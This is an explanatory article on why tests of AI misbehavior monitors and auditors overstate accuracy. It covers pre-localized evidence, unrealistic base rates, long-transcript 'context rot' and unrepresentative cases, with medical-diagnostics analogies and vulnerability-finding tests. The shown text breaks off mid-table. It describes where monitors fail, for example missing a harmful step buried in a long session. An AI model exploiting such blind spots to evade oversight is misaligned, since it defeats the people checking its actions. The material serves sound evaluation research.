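# How Tests of AI Misbehavior Detectors Overstate Accuracy by Pointing to the Evidence

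## What a detector's accuracy figure measures

Companies that build AI systems increasingly use other AI systems to check on them. One model may read a coding agent's logs for signs of sabotage, and another may question a suspect model to find out whether it has a hidden goal. A detector is any person, model or tool that judges whether an AI system has misbehaved. To test a detector, researchers collect some cases where they know the system misbehaved and some where they know it didn't, run the detector on both, and count its mistakes. The resulting accuracy figure depends heavily on exactly what they show the detector.

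Suppose an AI agent works through a session of a thousand steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. At step 612 it copies a customer's password to an outside server, and the other steps are all ordinary work. Two teams test the same detector on sessions like this one. One team shows it only the harmful step and asks whether the action is harmful. The other gives it the whole transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, reasoning and tool use, and asks whether anything harmful happened. The detection rates the two teams get can differ widely. *Classifier Context Rot* tested three leading AI models as detectors and found that they missed the same harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity came first.

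In use, nobody tells the detector about step 612, so it has to judge the whole transcript. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) describes the quantity that matters as the probability that, once the agent is deployed, the detector fails to flag the transcript containing the agent's first dangerous action.

The detector in this example is a monitor, which reads the record of what an AI agent did and flags it if it looks suspicious, often for a person to review. An auditor investigates a model or a body of code over many steps before giving a verdict. A probe is a small classifier that turns a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) into a score for some property, such as deception. An interpretability agent is an AI agent that runs experiments on a model's internal parts to explain what they do.

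### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Sensitivity is the share of guilty cases the detector flags, and the remainder is the miss rate. Specificity is the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged, and the remainder is the false alarm rate. Some benchmarks, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), report the two error rates instead, which give the same information. A detector that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but is useless, so neither number means much without the other.

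Someone who has just received an alert wants to know something else, namely whether the alert is real. The share of flagged cases that are guilty is the predictive value (machine-learning papers call it precision), and it depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are guilty where the detector is at work. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, gives the standard formula. With π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

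predictive value = π × Se / (π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp))

On a test set of 1,000 sessions with misbehavior and 1,000 without, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity raises 900 true alarms and 10 false ones, a predictive value of about 99%. If it is then used where one session in a thousand involves misbehavior, 100,000 sessions will include 100 with misbehavior, of which it flags 90. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 other sessions, which is 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are then real, so its predictive value is about 8%, even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

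The formula also shows that, at that base rate, reducing false alarms can help much more than raising sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the predictive value only from 8% to 9%, while a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to 47%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, concluding that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate limits such a system.

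Tests of AI misbehavior detectors rarely come near realistic base rates. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, note that misuse is more common in a benchmark built to study it than in the world. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets in eleven published evaluations, none of which varied that share. A high share of positive cases raises precision. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of the 165 test runs were failures, and precision was 0.97 to 0.99. The paper then recomputes precision for a detector that catches 63% of failures at a 10% false alarm rate, and gets 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% fail.

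Many detectors give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Researchers can compare such detectors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it for medicine as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores above a randomly chosen healthy one. The same definition applies to misbehavior detectors, with guilty and innocent cases in place of diseased and healthy ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC does not depend on the base rate, it is convenient for ranking detectors but a poor guide to how likely a flag is to be correct. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2%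 of sessions were attacks, its predictive value at the chosen threshold would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every true one.

### Finding, recognizing and reporting

None of these measures shows how the detector came across the evidence. Search-and-rescue planners have accounted for this kind of problem for decades. To find a life raft, a crew has to fly over the right patch of sea and notice the raft when it is there. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) multiplies the probabilities of these two events. If there is a 60% chance that the raft lies in the area the crew covers, and the crew spots 75% of the rafts it flies over, it has a 45% chance of finding the raft. According to the manual, the detection probability alone is "not a valid measure of the search's chances for success."

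A detector of AI misbehavior has one more opportunity to fail, because it can notice a fault and then keep quiet about it. An auditor might see an odd line of code, talk itself into an innocent explanation, and leave the line out of its final report. So:

end-to-end sensitivity = P(examines the right place) × P(recognizes the fault, given that) × P(reports it, given that)

This is the chain rule of probability, which doesn't require the stages to be independent. An end-to-end test, in which the detector must find the evidence itself in material of realistic size, measures the whole product. A test on pre-localized evidence, which researchers have already narrowed down to the place where the misbehavior lies, sets the first factor to 1. Suppose an auditor opens the right file half the time, recognizes the flaw in 90% of those cases, and reports 95% of the flaws it recognizes. Its end-to-end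 sensitivity is about 43%, but it would score about 86% if researchers gave it the right file.

How much this matters depends on how many misses come from failures of search, which researchers have measured in radiology. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they looked for nodules on chest X-rays. They classed a miss as a search error if the radiologist's eyes never landed on the nodule, a recognition error if they rested near it for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if they stayed longer. About 30% of misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

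Those shares allow a rough calculation. If radiologists with this pattern of errors read films containing 1,000 nodules and missed 300, they would have never looked at 90, failed to recognize 75, and dismissed 135. They would have looked at 910 nodules and reported 700, so a test that pointed to each nodule would put their sensitivity at about 77% instead of 70%, a modest overstatement, if pointing changed nothing else. The pattern varies a lot between tasks, however, so there is no general correction factor to borrow from medicine or any other field. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* reports almost no search errors in virtual fly-throughs of the colon, and an even split between search and recognition errors for tiny calcium deposits in three-dimensional breast images. For mammography, *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*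 cites estimates that 24% to 36% of missed targets lay in areas the radiologist never searched.

When a language model works as an auditor, researchers can estimate the formula's first factor directly from the log of files it opened. A monitor that takes in an entire transcript at once leaves no such record, so researchers can't tell whether it never attended to step 612 or attended to it and saw nothing wrong. Showing a detector only the relevant step may also raise the later factors, because the other 999 steps aren't there to distract it and it may infer that someone picked the step for a reason. Dividing the full-session figure by the isolated-step figure gives the combined loss, which is often what a user needs, but does not show how much of that loss comes from the search.

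A detector's accuracy figure also depends on what the test counts as a hit. Many tests credit a monitor for any flag on a session that contains misbehavior, even a flag raised over a harmless step, so a monitor can score well on whole sessions without finding the misbehavior. Pramod and colleagues give credit only if the first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completes the harm.

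### False alarms that accumulate with search

A detector that has to search for the evidence can miss it, and the more material it searches, the more chances it has to flag something innocent. A code auditor with a 1% false alarm rate per file will raise about ten false alarms on a clean project of 1,000 files. If the errors are independent from file to file, the chance that it flags at least one file in such a project is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%.

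The errors are probably not independent, because files in one project share authors and habits. The same harmless quirk may set off several false alarms in one project and none in the next. This clustering leaves the average at ten per project but lowers the share of projects with at least one. Even so, the auditor can learn very little about the per-project rate from the per-file rate. If errors were independent, keeping false alarms down to 1% of clean projects would require a per-file rate of about one in 100,000.

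If one file in the project has a real flaw and the auditor catches flawed files 90% of the time, the auditor raises on average 0.9 true alarms and about ten false ones, so about 8% of its alarms are real. This is the same as the earlier base-rate example, because one flawed file in a thousand is a base rate of one in a thousand, even if every project contains a flaw.

Tests on isolated steps or files do not reveal this problem, because each innocent case gives the detector only one chance to raise a false alarm. Some researchers do count errors over the whole search. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for judging agents' runs in progress, records the highest step score in each successful run and sets its threshold from those maxima, which keeps the false alarm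 rate for entire runs under a chosen limit. Longer runs tend to have higher maxima by chance, so they require a higher threshold, which makes the detector miss more of the runs it should flag. A long search can therefore lower sensitivity even when the detector examines every step.

### Supplied location and unrepresentative cases

A test can overstate a detector's accuracy by showing the detector where the evidence is, or by using guilty and innocent cases unlike those the detector will meet in practice. A test can have either fault without the other. It might use whole transcripts but fill them with blatant sabotage that no competent agent would attempt, or it might use subtle, real flaws but give the detector the exact file.

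Unrepresentative test cases are harder to correct for than an unrealistic base rate. Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can put a new base rate into the formula and get a corrected predictive value. But this correction works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in the field as in the test, and they are not if the field has subtler guilty cases or more suspicious-looking innocent ones. Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the innocent cases. Their detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary innocent sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are innocent sessions that closely resemble guilty ones. At the same 2% attack rate, its predictive value was 11.7% if all the innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. Medical researchers call this kind of error spectrum bias, and they distinguish it from verification bias, which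 arises when the detector's verdict determines which cases anyone checks.

False alarm figures also depend on the dataset. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors concerned safe sessions, across four pairings of a monitor with a dataset. With the same monitors and a lower base rate of unsafe sessions, the share of false alarms would be higher.

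### When a test of one stage is legitimate

A test can reasonably tell a detector where the evidence is if the detector will also be told this in use. For example, a reviewer checking a single proposed code change already knows where to look. Developers who want to know why a detector fails also need to test its stages separately, because better search will not help a monitor that cannot recognize a harmful step when shown that step alone.

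American regulators of medical software distinguish between finding a lesion and characterizing it. The federal rule *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, published in the eCFR, covers software that characterizes lesions already identified on a scan. AGORA's *Medical image analyzer* reproduces the rule for a separate class, software that directs a clinician's attention to suspicious parts of an image. The FDA's *Product Classification* database lists another type that detects, localizes and characterizes lesions. A company that sells only characterization software can test only characterization, but the eCFR rule requires it to show that the software improves scan readers' performance in the intended population and to describe the mix of cases in its test.

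*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) is also plain about its scope. It concerns agents that explain the parts of a circuit, a set of model components that together carry out a task, and it states that the circuit has already been identified. A good result there is evidence that an agent can explain components, but showing that it can find them would take a different test.

Supplying the location does not always make the task easier, because an excerpt can leave out the evidence. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined popular datasets in which a detector sees one function, a self-contained block of code, and must say whether it has a security flaw. The paper found that for more than 90% of the functions, nobody could decide without more context. One of its example functions crashes if another part of the program calls it with the number zero.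 That is a flaw only if the rest of the program ever lets a zero through, which the excerpt does not show.

Detectors do badly on some versions of the test. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites a benchmark of paired functions on which every model listed, small or large, scored between 49% and 54%. Missing context may not be the only reason, since an earlier analysis traced low scores on paired tests to models giving the same answer for both functions. On the unpaired datasets, however, published detectors had scored well, and Risse and colleagues matched their scores with a simple classifier that used only how often each word appeared in the code.

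## Medical tests that looked better on unrepresentative patients

By the 1970s, doctors had seen many diagnostic tests arrive with impressive accuracy figures and then turn out to be worthless. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of evaluations to find out why and identified two main faults. Researchers had tested too narrow a range of people, both with and without the disease, and they had not kept the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. The first fault became known as spectrum bias.

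A well-known example, described by Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, is carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein found in fetal colon tissue and in colon cancers. An early study found high levels of CEA in the blood of 35 of 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum. Levels were much lower in healthy people and in people with various other conditions, so CEA looked useful for diagnosing bowel cancer and perhaps screening for it. Accuracy fell sharply in later studies that included people with earlier cancers and people with other bowel diseases. Doctors gave up on CEA for diagnosis and screening, and kept it only for following patients already known to have the disease.

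LeBel, Deodhar and Brown published one of the retests in 1972, *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*. The test was positive in 46 of 56 patients with colorectal cancer, or 82%, which is lower than 35 of 36 but still respectable. The bigger problem was false positives, which occurred in 2 of 14 healthy people and 28 of 38 patients with inflamed bowels (colitis, ileitis or diverticulitis). Specificity was 86% against healthy controls but 26% against patients with bowel inflammation, whom a doctor might need to tell apart from cancer patients. Another group had found only one positive among 41 colitis patients, and that patient turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues suspected that severity explained the difference, since their colitis patients were very ill and needed surgery, while most of the other group's were outpatients.

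The choice of patients doesn't explain everything that went wrong with CEA. LeBel and colleagues had modified the assay, and they counted anything above 1 nanogram per milliliter as positive. They also saw no link between CEA and the stage of the cancer, though others did. *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer* cites a study of 358 colon cancer patients in which CEA exceeded 5 nanograms in 4% of those at stage I, 25% at stage II, 44% at stage III and 65% at stage IV. A review cited in the same article puts the stage IV figure at 83% with a threshold of 2.5 nanograms. That is still well below the first study's 35 in 36, so advanced disease alone probably didn't produce that result.

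### How the mix of patients changes the totals

Sensitivity is an average over all the sick people in a study, and specificity is an average over everyone else. Both can change a lot when the mix of people changes, even if the test performs the same on each kind of person. The table below shows two invented studies of the same blood test. Each has 100 people with bowel cancer and 100 without.

| Group | Chance of a positive result | People in study A | People in study B |
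|---|---|---|---|
| Early cancer | 30% | 10 | 60 |
| Advanced cancer | 90% | 90 | 40 |
| Healthy | 5% | 100 | 60 |
| Other bowel disease | 40% | 0 | 40 |

In study A, the test catches 3 early and 81 advanced cancers and flags 5 healthy people, giving a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 95%. In study B, it catches 18 early and 36 advanced cancers and raises 19 false alarms, giving a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 81%. If the patients in study B resemble those at an ordinary clinic, study A overstates both figures.

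A test can do better on the very sick and the very healthy because many diseases lie on a continuous scale with a cutoff, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) point out in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. In one of their examples, people have diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 millimoles per liter. Any measurement of glucose has some error, but a person whose true level is 12 will still test positive and a person at 4.5 will still test negative, so the mistakes are concentrated among people close to 7. A study that recruits the obviously ill and the obviously well leaves out most of the people the test gets wrong.

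Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this in two populations, each with the disease in 20% of people. In the first, the underlying trait followed a single bell curve, with many people near the line between well and ill, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, people fell into two clusters, one mostly well and one mostly ill, and sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

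They also give the example of a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. In a first, hypothetical study, the 40 infected patients came from an ear, nose and throat clinic and the 60 controls from an orthopedic clinic, and sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result would then be right 78% of the time. In a second study, in the general population, sensitivity was 72% and specificity was 92%, so a positive result would be right only half the time. The doctor used the correct base rate in both calculations, but the first answer is too high because the sensitivity and specificity were measured on people unlike the doctor's own patients.

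### How much study design inflates accuracy

The ear, nose and throat study has a case-control design, meaning that researchers separately pick people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. The main alternative is to enroll consecutive patients, taking everyone who meets the entry criteria over some period and finding out afterwards who was ill. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that case-control studies tend to include people who are more clearly ill or more clearly healthy than those seen in a clinic. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes the patients in such studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy."

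Leaving out patients who are hard to diagnose can also make a test look more accurate, even in studies without separate control groups. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the legs. One study, in which emergency clinicians scanned consecutively enrolled patients, reported sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 89%. Others that did not enroll consecutive patients reported sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 91.8% to 100%. Those studies may have left out complex cases, patients who were hard to scan, or ambiguous results, though they could have differed in other ways.

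To measure such effects across many tests, researchers need a single number for accuracy. They usually use the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it:

diagnostic odds ratio = [Se / (1 − Se)] / [(1 − Sp) / Sp]

A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 4 divided by 0.25, or 16. In the table above, study A has a ratio of about 100, and study B has a ratio of about 5.

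Lijmer and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies covering 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests, and compared studies of the same test with and without particular design faults. Their best-known finding, which Pavlou and colleagues cite, is that case-control designs inflated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). That would take the test with 80% sensitivity and specificity to about 87% on both. A threefold increase is enough to mislead a buyer, but it is much smaller than the twentyfold gap between the invented studies.

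Rutjes and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used. They estimated that comparing severe cases with healthy controls inflated the diagnostic odds ratio 4.9 times, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 37.3. For the test at 80%, that range would mean a result anywhere between 76% and 96%. The interval is so wide because only five studies, in two of the meta-analyses, had this design. The overstatement was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. They had firmer evidence on milder faults. Failing to enroll consecutive patients raised the diagnostic odds ratio by about 50%, and collecting data retrospectively raised it by about 60%.

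Rutjes and colleagues also found that one way of selecting patients makes tests look worse. Studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test reported diagnostic odds ratios about half as large as those in studies that chose patients by their symptoms. The researchers speculate that patients who are very likely to be ill skip the test and go straight to treatment or further investigation, while those who are very unlikely to be ill never get it, which leaves the difficult cases in the middle.

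Li, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Methodological bias and variation of systematic reviews on diagnostic test accuracy*, pooled 550 studies from 23 meta-analyses and found no significant difference in accuracy between those with representative patients and the rest. The flaws that did affect results concerned the reference standard, the method used to determine who is ill. Where the reference standard was not independent of the test under study, the diagnostic odds ratio was 2.4 times higher. Li and colleagues used a checklist question to judge whether patients were representative, which may combine mildly unusual samples with the extreme ones that Lijmer's group singled out.

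Unrepresentative patients can also have little effect on a test's measured accuracy. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* recalculated its results after dropping four studies that had enrolled control patients nobody suspected of having the disease. The five remaining studies gave 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, not materially different from the full set. But the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so a moderate effect is still possible. In theory, the effect should be small where a disease is either plainly present or plainly absent and the test is equally likely to err in both groups. By contrast, Pavlou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants in which measured accuracy, on an odds scale, was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without them. Because the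 effect varies so much between tests, an average such as Lijmer's threefold figure cannot be used to correct the results of any one test.

### When a difference between subgroups misleads

A test's accuracy almost always varies somewhat between groups of patients, and some of that variation does no harm. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) propose a way to tell which variation is harmful, using data on 1,781 women who had a cervical smear. Every woman also had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, followed by a biopsy if anything looked abnormal.

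They call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between subgroups a spectrum effect. It becomes a spectrum bias only if it also changes the likelihood ratios, which determine how much a test result changes the odds that the patient has the disease. A positive result multiplies those odds by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate. A negative result multiplies them by the negative likelihood ratio, which is the miss rate divided by specificity.

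Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate in young women, and 40% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate in older women. A positive result multiplies the odds by 8 in both groups, so a doctor who acts only on positive results can use the same multiplier for both. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.22 in the young women and by 0.63 in the older women, so it is much less reassuring for the older women. If sensitivity or specificity differs between groups, at least one likelihood ratio must differ too, because the two ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity. However, the difference may be too small to matter or to detect.

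When pathologists read the smears in the ordinary way, age affected sensitivity and specificity, but Elie and Coste detected no effect on the likelihood ratios after allowing for other factors. The reason the women were tested mattered much more. Sensitivity was 93% and specificity 60% among 461 women referred to a clinic because of an earlier abnormal smear, compared with 70% and 94% among 1,320 women attending for routine screening. A study at the referral clinic would therefore have overstated the test's sensitivity in screening and understated its specificity. The diagnostic odds ratio works out at about 20 in the clinic and 37 in screening, so the test looked worse overall in the referred women, as Rutjes and colleagues found for selection by referral.

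The positive likelihood ratio was 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the referral clinic. About 5% of the screened women had the disease. Using the screening ratio, a positive smear raises a woman's probability of disease from 5% to about 41%. A doctor who used the clinic's ratio instead would calculate about 12% and might not think a biopsy urgent.

### Credit only for the right place

Reading scans poses a further problem that blood tests don't, because a lesion could be in many places. A radiologist can call a chest X-ray abnormal because of a harmless shadow on the right side while missing a tumor on the left. Ordinary scoring counts this as correct because the patient does have a tumor.

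Researchers in medical imaging developed scoring methods that require the reader to say where the lesion is. In localization ROC analysis (LROC), the reader gives each image a suspicion score and marks the most suspicious place. A lesion counts as detected only if the image's score is above the threshold and the mark falls on the lesion or within a set distance of it. Free-response ROC analysis (FROC) suits scans that may contain several lesions or none. The reader marks every place that seems suspicious and scores each one, and researchers plot the share of lesions correctly marked against the average number of false marks per image.

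In an invented example, a radiologist reads 100 X-rays with one lung nodule each and 100 clean ones. The radiologist marks the nodule on 60 of the films with nodules. On 30 of the clean films, the radiologist mistakes something harmless, such as two crossing blood vessels, for a nodule. Films with nodules contain crossing blood vessels too, so we should expect a false mark on about 30%, or 12, of the 40 films where the radiologist missed the nodule.

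Ordinary scoring counts all 72 "abnormal" verdicts on the diseased films as correct, so sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 70%. LROC scoring counts the 12 lucky verdicts as misses, so sensitivity falls to 60% at the same false alarm rate. For FROC, suppose the radiologist also marks one harmless shadow on each of 30% of the films where they found the nodule. The total is then 60 false marks on 200 films, so the radiologist finds 60% of nodules with 0.3 false marks per film.

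Ordinary scoring raises sensitivity more for readers who find fewer lesions. If L is the share of lesions the reader correctly marks and f is the false alarm rate on clean films, ordinary sensitivity in this example is L + (1 − L) × f. A reader who never found a nodule but flagged 30% of films at random would still have a sensitivity of 30%. Location scoring also gives guessing a lower score. If each image has 20 equally likely places for a lesion and the reader picks one at random, with a random score, the area under the LROC curve is only 0.025 instead of the usual 0.5, because the guess must be in the right place and also score higher than a clean image.

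Whether a radiologist deserves credit for calling an X-ray abnormal but marking the wrong spot depends on how the result is used. If every abnormal X-ray leads to a CT scan of the whole chest, the "abnormal" verdict is enough, because the scan may well find the nodule. If the mark guides a biopsy needle, the surgeon will sample healthy tissue.

A study of American police officers trained to judge what kind of drug has impaired a driver had both loose scoring and a narrow range of cases. It is among the studies reviewed in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013). Laboratory tests supported the officers 94% of the time when they said a driver had taken drugs. But the study counted a prediction as correct if the laboratory found any drug other than alcohol, so an officer who named a stimulant got credit when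 the driver had taken a depressant. Other officers had also already arrested all the drivers as impaired, and the researchers included drivers only if the impairment was visible on a brief examination.

### Searchers miss more when targets are rare

A test that includes too many targets can change what human readers expect to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a simplified version of screening luggage. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten had a tool, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. With targets so rare, they tended to answer "no" too quickly to have searched properly.

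An evaluation with targets in half its images would have measured these volunteers' sensitivity at 93%, but their sensitivity would be 70% in a job where one image in a hundred contained a target. The experiment used volunteers and artificial pictures, so the exact figures may not apply to trained professionals.

In medicine too, the expectations of the person reading a test may affect its measured accuracy. Elie and Coste list a 1996 study of X-rays of the lung arteries in which measured accuracy varied with how common blood clots were. Their own smear data also suggest an effect. Besides the routine reading, two pathologists read each slide without knowing the woman's history and settled disagreements by consensus or with an outside expert. In the referral clinic, specificity was 60% in the routine reading and 77% in the blinded one, while sensitivity fell from 93% to 89%. Pathologists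 who knew that a woman had already had an abnormal smear were apparently more likely to call a normal slide abnormal, though part of the improvement may come from having two readers.

Testing readers at a realistic base rate takes a lot of work because they have to read so many images. To include 100 images with a lesion, a test set needs only 200 images if half of them have one, but 10,000 if one in a hundred does.

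### Why researchers still use case-control designs

The main argument for case-control studies is that they need far fewer participants when a disease is rare. To estimate a sensitivity of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 96 people with the disease. If one person in a thousand has it, a study of consecutive patients would have to enroll about 96,000 people and establish the true diagnosis for each one. A case-control study can estimate sensitivity just as precisely with 96 known patients and a similar number of controls.

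Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, show how few cases an unselected population can yield. They measured CEA in stored blood from 956 people aged 60 or over in Busselton, a farming district in Western Australia, and reviewed their health over the next four years. They found only 24 cases of cancer, even when they combined six types associated with CEA. Six of those 24 people had tested positive, and doctors had suspected cancer in three of the six before the blood was taken.

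Case-control studies are also a reasonable way to discard bad ideas early. Jaeschke and colleagues note that almost any test can tell healthy people from severely ill ones, so passing such a trial is weak evidence that a test is useful. Failing even this easy comparison is a strong reason to drop a marker, and a laboratory can run the trial in weeks on samples it already has. Pavlou and colleagues report that radiology researchers still typically start this way when validating deep learning software, because the design is convenient and makes it easier to establish the true diagnosis.

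Accuracy measured on unrepresentative patients does harm when people treat it as an estimate of performance in practice. *Evaluating diagnostic strategies for early detection of cancer* says that the vast majority of apparently promising cancer tests failed because they performed poorly in the low-prevalence populations they were meant for. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* recommends treating high AUROCs as development estimates unless the study recruited the people the test is intended for or used samples taken before diagnosis.

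Case-control studies are much better when they use samples taken before diagnosis. Thomas, Fourkala and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125 for the early detection*, used samples from a British ovarian cancer screening trial in which more than 50,000 women gave blood every year. They picked 40 women who later developed colorectal cancer, 20 who developed benign growths, and 40 matched women who developed neither. All had joined the trial without active cancer, so the cases weren't chosen for being obviously ill. In the year before diagnosis, CEA above 5 nanograms identified 25% of the cancers at 95% specificity. Over the four years before diagnosis, it identified 13% at 94% specificity. CYFRA21-1, another candidate marker, detected only 4 of the 40 cancers in the final year, so the researchers could rule it out for screening without testing tens of thousands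 of women.

The Busselton survey offers a rough check on these figures, since it used the same threshold and also followed people for four years. Apart from three people whose cancers doctors already suspected, 21 people went on to develop cancer, and CEA had been high in 3 of them, or 14%. Specificity was about 96%. The two studies covered different cancers and the numbers are small, but the results from 100 carefully chosen women were almost the same as those from nearly a thousand unselected people, and both studies found sensitivity far below 35 out of 36.

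## Software flaws sought in a whole file and in a single function

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Within days, security companies were arguing over whether small, cheap models could have found the same flaws.

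These flaws were ordinary programming mistakes, some of them decades old, and no AI system introduced them. Finding them is similar to auditing code for sabotage by an AI agent, but it is not the same as catching misbehavior. The dispute matters for testing detectors because several groups tried AI models on the same flaws but gave the models different amounts of help finding them.

Most of the argument was about two flaws. One is in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. A function that checks credentials arriving over the network copies each one into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. The other flaw, in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security, is much harder to see. It depends on three things at once: a missing check on a number in an incoming message, a comparison that gives wrong answers when two numbers are very far apart, and a write through a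 pointer that no longer points to anything.

### How Anthropic's system searched

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a search in which a model first scores each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. The system then runs many copies of Mythos, each concentrating on a different file, starting with the highest-scoring files. Each copy is essentially told to find a security vulnerability in the program. It can read code and run the software to test its suspicions, and it reports either that it found nothing or that it found a bug, with a demonstration. Another copy of Mythos then reads each bug report and judges whether the bug is real and important.

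Nobody told Mythos which function to examine, but the system narrowed each copy's search to one file. In terms of the stage formula, the ranking raises the chance that some copy examines the right place, and running the software reduces false alarms. Most of the flaws Anthropic described were memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically.

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the famous flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues say this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight," because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. One success in a thousand runs does not mean the sensitivity was 0.1%, since most of the runs presumably focused on other files.

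The false alarm rate is also unclear. In their Schneier on Security essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complain that outsiders don't know how often Mythos wrongly flagged code before any filtering. Anthropic reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but those reports had already passed the company's own triage.

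### AISLE's test on the isolated function

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws, quickly tested how much of this analysis smaller models could reproduce. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models the one FreeBSD function that contained the flaw. AISLE also told the models that the function handles credentials from the network and that the credential's length comes from the incoming message. Each model got a single request, with no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

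The explanation in the prompt was a real help. An auditor must know that an outsider controls the length to see that the copy is dangerous, and in a full search the auditor would have to find that out by tracing other code.

The OpenBSD function was harder, even with help. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider "wraparound," which is why the comparison in the OpenBSD code fails. Only one of the eight models gave the full explanation, and a second gave part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

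### Semgrep's test at two levels

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, published the most direct comparison, *Needles and haystacks* (2026), on April 17. It tested five models on both flaws, first with the whole file and then with only the faulty function. Each model had eight runs at each level, with a plain prompt asking it to find the vulnerability. The table below counts the FreeBSD runs in which the model gave the faulty function as its main finding and identified at least part of the flaw's mechanism.

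| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
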